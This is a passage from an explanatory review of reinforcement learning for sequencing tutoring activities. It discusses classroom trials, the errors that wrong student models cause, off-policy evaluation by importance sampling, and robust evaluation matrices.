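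The result is based on 770 of the 1,047 students. Following their preregistered plan, the researchers excluded 94 who had not taken the exam and 29 flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students, whose course was faster and had no working RL algorithm for about the first half. That is a sensible reason, and the two groups lost almost the same share of students overall (26.7% of controls and 26.2% of the adaptive group). But the conclusion depends on excluding the final-year students, because including them lowers the estimate to 0.11, which narrowly misses significance. The trial also does not establish that these students responded differently from the rest, because the difference between the two effects was not significant.

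Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). This fits the prior-knowledge explanation, though the difference between the two groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

It is less clear that students needed RL to get this benefit. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and got harder ones on average. A fixed order that moved on from easy problems sooner might have produced some of the same gain. The researchers argue against this because harder problems had no significant overall effect in their pilot study, where they assigned difficulty at random. But that analysis included only 28 students, so it could easily have missed an effect.

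The trial also doesn't show that RL can order a whole curriculum. The course designers set the order of topics, so every student learned conditionals before loops and loops before functions. The algorithm never had to choose the next topic or decide whether to return to an earlier one, which the policies in the review's least successful group had to do.

Later evidence on mathematics is mixed. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* surveys earlier trials, including two from 2024. In an experiment by Clément and colleagues with 265 second-graders, a multi-armed bandit beat a human expert's sequence on test scores. In one by Alam and colleagues with 212 undergraduates, deep RL did not significantly beat a simple order of increasing difficulty.

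## What happens when the model of the student is wrong?

A policy derived from a student model suits students who behave as the model predicts, but real students may not. Doroudi and colleagues call these models "generally incorrect" because researchers have too little data to estimate the parameters well and the model's form may be wrong.

More data reduces errors in a model's parameters. Suppose an exercise teaches a skill to 30% of students. An estimate based on 20 students could easily be 20% or 40%, while one based on 2,000 would usually be within two percentage points. More data does not fix model misspecification, in which the form of the model is wrong. Standard BKT, for example, predicts no forgetting even after researchers fit it to a million students' records.

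### Stopping too early, and leaving things out

The earlier BKT example shows how a wrong model can end practice too early. The program used a guess rate of 0.20 and stopped practice after two correct answers, when its estimate reached 0.96. Suppose the true guess rate is 0.50, as on true-or-false questions, and the other numbers are right. The first correct answer then raises the probability that the student knows the skill from 0.40 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.30), or about 0.55, and the learning step raises it to 0.64. After the second correct answer, it is only 0.81. About one in five students who stop at this point have not learned the skill, compared with the one in 25 implied by the program's estimate. A student would need four correct answers in a row for the correct estimate to pass 0.95.

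More data would correct the guess rate if the error came from a small sample, but not if some questions are easier to guess than others. Suppose two-fifths of the questions are true-or-false and the rest have open answers that nobody can guess. The average guess rate is then 0.20, so a model with a single guess rate for the skill will stay near that number however many students it is fitted to. Students who happen to get two true-or-false questions will stop too early, and those who get open questions will practise longer than they need to.

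A policy can also neglect whatever its model leaves out. In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) trained a tutoring program on simulated students who never forgot anything. The program, which could teach, quiz or review, brought the students to mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed or random order. It came to favour quizzes, which made up 36% to 39% of its actions, while review made up about 30%. Students who never forget have little reason to review, but real students would probably need more of it.

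The shift towards quizzes was small, and the missing model of forgetting may not be its only cause, since a correct quiz answer earned a point while teaching and review earned nothing directly. Hallmark did not run a version with forgetting, so the simulation can't separate the two explanations. The reported total rewards, about 125 per run, are also hard to reconcile with a stated bonus of 500 for reaching mastery.

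### Why a model overrates its own policy

Before trying a policy on students, researchers want to estimate how well it will do. The easiest way is to simulate students with the model that produced the policy and average their total reward. This average, called the policy's expected cumulative reward (ECR), tends to be too high.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose ten activities each teach a skill to 30% of students, and 20 students have tried each one. An optimiser will choose the activity with the best record, and the model will predict, on average, a success rate of about 46% for it. With 2,000 students per activity, that prediction would fall to about 32%.

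Misspecification inflates ECR, and more data can't fix this because the simulated students are based on the same false assumption as the policy. In the BKT example, if the simulation used a guess rate of 0.20, 96% of the simulated students who stopped after two correct answers would know the skill. Simulating more students would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

ECR is even less reliable for choosing between models. Min Chi's team fitted several MDPs that described the student's state in different ways, computed the best policy for each, and used the ECRs to decide which policy to try. Each policy's ECR is calculated with the model that produced it, which favors models that overestimate reward. Mandel, Liu and colleagues proved in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014) that ECR is not statistically consistent, so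 it may not approach the policy's true value even with unlimited data.

The review names three experiments in which a single model overestimated how well an adaptive policy would do, and the policy did not significantly beat its baseline. These were Chi's 2010 physics experiment, a 2014 study by Rowe and colleagues with a story-based learning program, and the reviewers' own first fractions experiment. But a policy can still work when its estimate is inflated. Chi's team used ECR in five papers on types of activity, and RL had a fairly good record in studies of that kind.

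Choosing the model that best predicts students' behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. When Mandel and colleagues increased the number of hidden states in a student model from five to 20, its predictions of new data kept improving, but the estimated value of its policy peaked at ten states and then dropped. A model can improve its predictions by capturing details that don't affect the next decision. The researchers compare this to a tea-making robot that predicts the exact temperature of lukewarm water when it only needs to detect whether the water is boiling.

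### Evaluating a policy without a student model

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well a different policy would do. One method, importance sampling, does this without a student model. It uses records from students whose activities were chosen partly at random, and gives more weight to students who got the activities that the new policy would have chosen.

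Let q be the policy that collected the data and π the new policy. For student i, let Gᵢ be the total reward, aₜ the activity at step t, and hₜ everything that happened before it. With m students, the estimate is

value of π ≈ (1/m) × the sum over students of wᵢGᵢ

where the weight wᵢ is the product, over all steps, of π(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ).

The ratio can be computed without a student model. The chance of any complete record is the chance that the policy picks each activity times the chance that the student responds as recorded. The student's responses depend on the activities, not on which policy chose them, so their probabilities are the same under π and q and cancel in the ratio. That leaves only the policies' probabilities, which researchers know. The method requires that q had some chance of choosing every activity that π might choose, so records from a completely fixed curriculum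 can't be used to evaluate a different order.

Suppose a program gave each of 400 students two activities, each time choosing at random between a worked example and a problem. Researchers want to evaluate a policy that always gives an example and then a problem. About 100 students will have had that sequence. Each of them gets a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4, and everyone else gets a weight of zero. If those 100 students averaged 12 points on the test, the estimate is 100 × 4 × 12 / 400 = 12.

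Mandel and colleagues used the method to choose a policy for Refraction, a fractions game in which players split laser beams to power spaceships. The program chose six of seven concepts and their order. Some concepts had to come before others, which left 560 possible fixed sequences. The team had records from about 11,300 players who had received randomly chosen valid concepts. They reduced the variance of the estimates by weighting each reward only by the choices before it, so a player whose sequence departed from the policy at the fourth step still counted towards the first three. They also tested each policy on data from weeks they had not used to derive it, because the players changed over time, for instance during school holidays.

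The team then tried four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each. The adaptive policy with the highest estimated reward earned 32% more reward than random order or the designers' own sequence, a difference of about one game level. The best fixed sequence was not significantly better than random. All four results fell within the 95% intervals the team had calculated beforehand. This is good evidence that the method can predict an experiment's outcome, here the number of concepts players would complete.

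### Why long sequences defeat importance sampling

Refraction needed only six decisions. If a program chooses at random between two activities ten times, on average only one student in 1,024 will match a given sequence. With many activities to choose from, the method fails after just a few decisions. In the reviewers' first round of data collection for their fractions tutor, the program eventually chose at random from 130 activities without repeating any. The chance of matching just three choices in order is 1 in 130 × 129 × 128, or about 1 in 2.1 million, and the team had data from just over 1,000 students.

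The estimates are still right on average, but that doesn't help much when choosing between policies. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) showed in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that the method can select the worse of two policies more often than not.

In an invented example, a program chose between two activities at random ten times for each of 500 students. Policy A follows a fixed ten-step sequence, and students who follow it average 12 points. Policy B fixes only the first activity and leaves the rest to chance, and its students average 10. About half the students match B, so its estimate will be close to 10. But there is a 61% chance that no student matches A, which would make A's estimate zero and B look better. If one student does match A, that student gets a weight of 1,024 and the estimate jumps to about 25. These errors average out over many datasets, but researchers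 usually have only one.

The same paper found that importance sampling unreasonably favours policies that produce shorter records, and proposed an estimator that reduces this bias. The bias matters in tutoring because students work at different speeds, so some policies lead to fewer completed activities than others. Off-policy evaluation can also go wrong when a policy changes only a little. In a Stanford course project, Bora found that changing about 11% of a tutoring policy's choices raised its estimated value by 60%, and attributed the increase to overestimation.

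The method works much better when each decision is independent of the others. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* describes a program that chose what help to give, such as a hint or a definition, after a wrong answer in six online science courses. At first, it chose at random in response to more than 23.8 million wrong answers. The researchers used these records to evaluate about 43,000 forms of help for 10,210 questions, keeping only questions with at least 100 records for each option. They then tested the resulting policy in 166,000 live practice sessions, where it did significantly better than random help.

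This is strong evidence for off-policy evaluation, but it concerns hints, not the order of activities. With about four options per question, roughly a quarter of the random records match any given choice. A million students would be enough to get 100 complete matches for a fixed sequence of six such choices, but not seven. Even with single decisions, the researchers had trouble finding the best help for a whole practice session because session results varied so much. For many questions, they instead optimised whether the student's second attempt was correct.

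### Testing each policy under several models

For longer sequences, researchers may have to go back to simulation. *Robust Evaluation Matrix (2017)* proposed a safer way to simulate, which the reviewers developed after their first fractions experiment. The robust evaluation matrix (REM) deliberately tests a policy on a different student model from the one the policy is based on, a difference the paper calls "model mismatch".

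Researchers first fit several plausible student models to past data. They then collect the policies they want to compare, including the baseline, and simulate every policy under every model. Each row of the matrix shows how the policies do with one kind of simulated student. In this invented example, the entries are average test scores:

| Model used to simulate students | Policy A, derived from model 1 | Policy B, derived from model 2 | Baseline |
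|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Model 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

If each policy is scored only by its own model, A beats B 11 to 10. But A does worse than the baseline under the other two models, while B beats the baseline under all three, so B is the safer choice for an experiment.

Another Stanford course project, Argento and Wu's *RL Reward Design in Personal Finance*, compared tutoring policies trained on a judge's preferences with policies trained on quiz scores. The preference-trained policies covered a broader range of topics under two student models based on BKT and a narrower range under a neural network model. Pooling the three models hid this difference, so it is important to look at each model's results separately.

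Two successful teams in the review had made similar checks. Lindsey's vocabulary policy relied on a shortcut that had come close to optimal under two models of memory, and Rafferty's team simulated its policies under three models of concept learning. Their success fits the idea that such checks help, but both teams also taught the kinds of material where RL usually did well.

### The second fractions experiment

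The reviewers gave REM a harder test by using it to choose a policy for a new experiment. Their first experiment had compared five policies across more than 300 students and found no significant differences. They had simulated 40 problems per student under every policy, but students with the baseline policy completed about 48, and those with the other policies averaged 28 or fewer. The baseline used only standard practice problems, which tended to be quicker, so the extra practice may have made up for its lack of variety.

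The team therefore added time to the simulations, drawing the time for each problem from past students' records. They also devised a simple new policy that gave the quickest problems first and skipped any problem whose skills the student had probably mastered, according to BKT. The baseline again cycled through problems on naming, comparing and adding fractions. REM predicted that the new policy would raise scores on a 16-point test by between 0.31 and 2.23 points, depending on the model, with most models predicting a gain of at least one point.

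The experiment involved 220 fourth- and fifth-graders. Students with the new policy averaged 7.97 on the final test, slightly below the baseline's 8.12. They had started lower and gained more on average (1.55 points compared with 1.32), but the difference in gains was not significant. An experiment of this size could easily miss a benefit of 0.31 points, but it would probably detect a two-point benefit.

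The reviewers found two likely reasons for the failed prediction. The new students differed from those in the earlier data, and the predicted benefit was much smaller when the team repeated the simulations for one school district. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) call this a common weakness of methods for choosing a policy, which often overlook differences between participants even though the program has no earlier records for a new student.

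The other reason, which the reviewers thought may have mattered more, was that the time a problem took depended on when students got it. Many of the "quick" problems had been quick because earlier students reached them after a lot of practice. They took much longer when the new policy put them first.

The models in the matrix described learning differently, but they all wrongly assumed that a problem would take as long as it had in the past, wherever it came in the sequence. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and adding more models with the same assumption would not have helped. The new policy was especially vulnerable to this mistake because it used those times to decide the order. "Where's the Reward?" suggests more careful modeling of how long students will take, or having the program adjust to each student's actual pace during the lesson.
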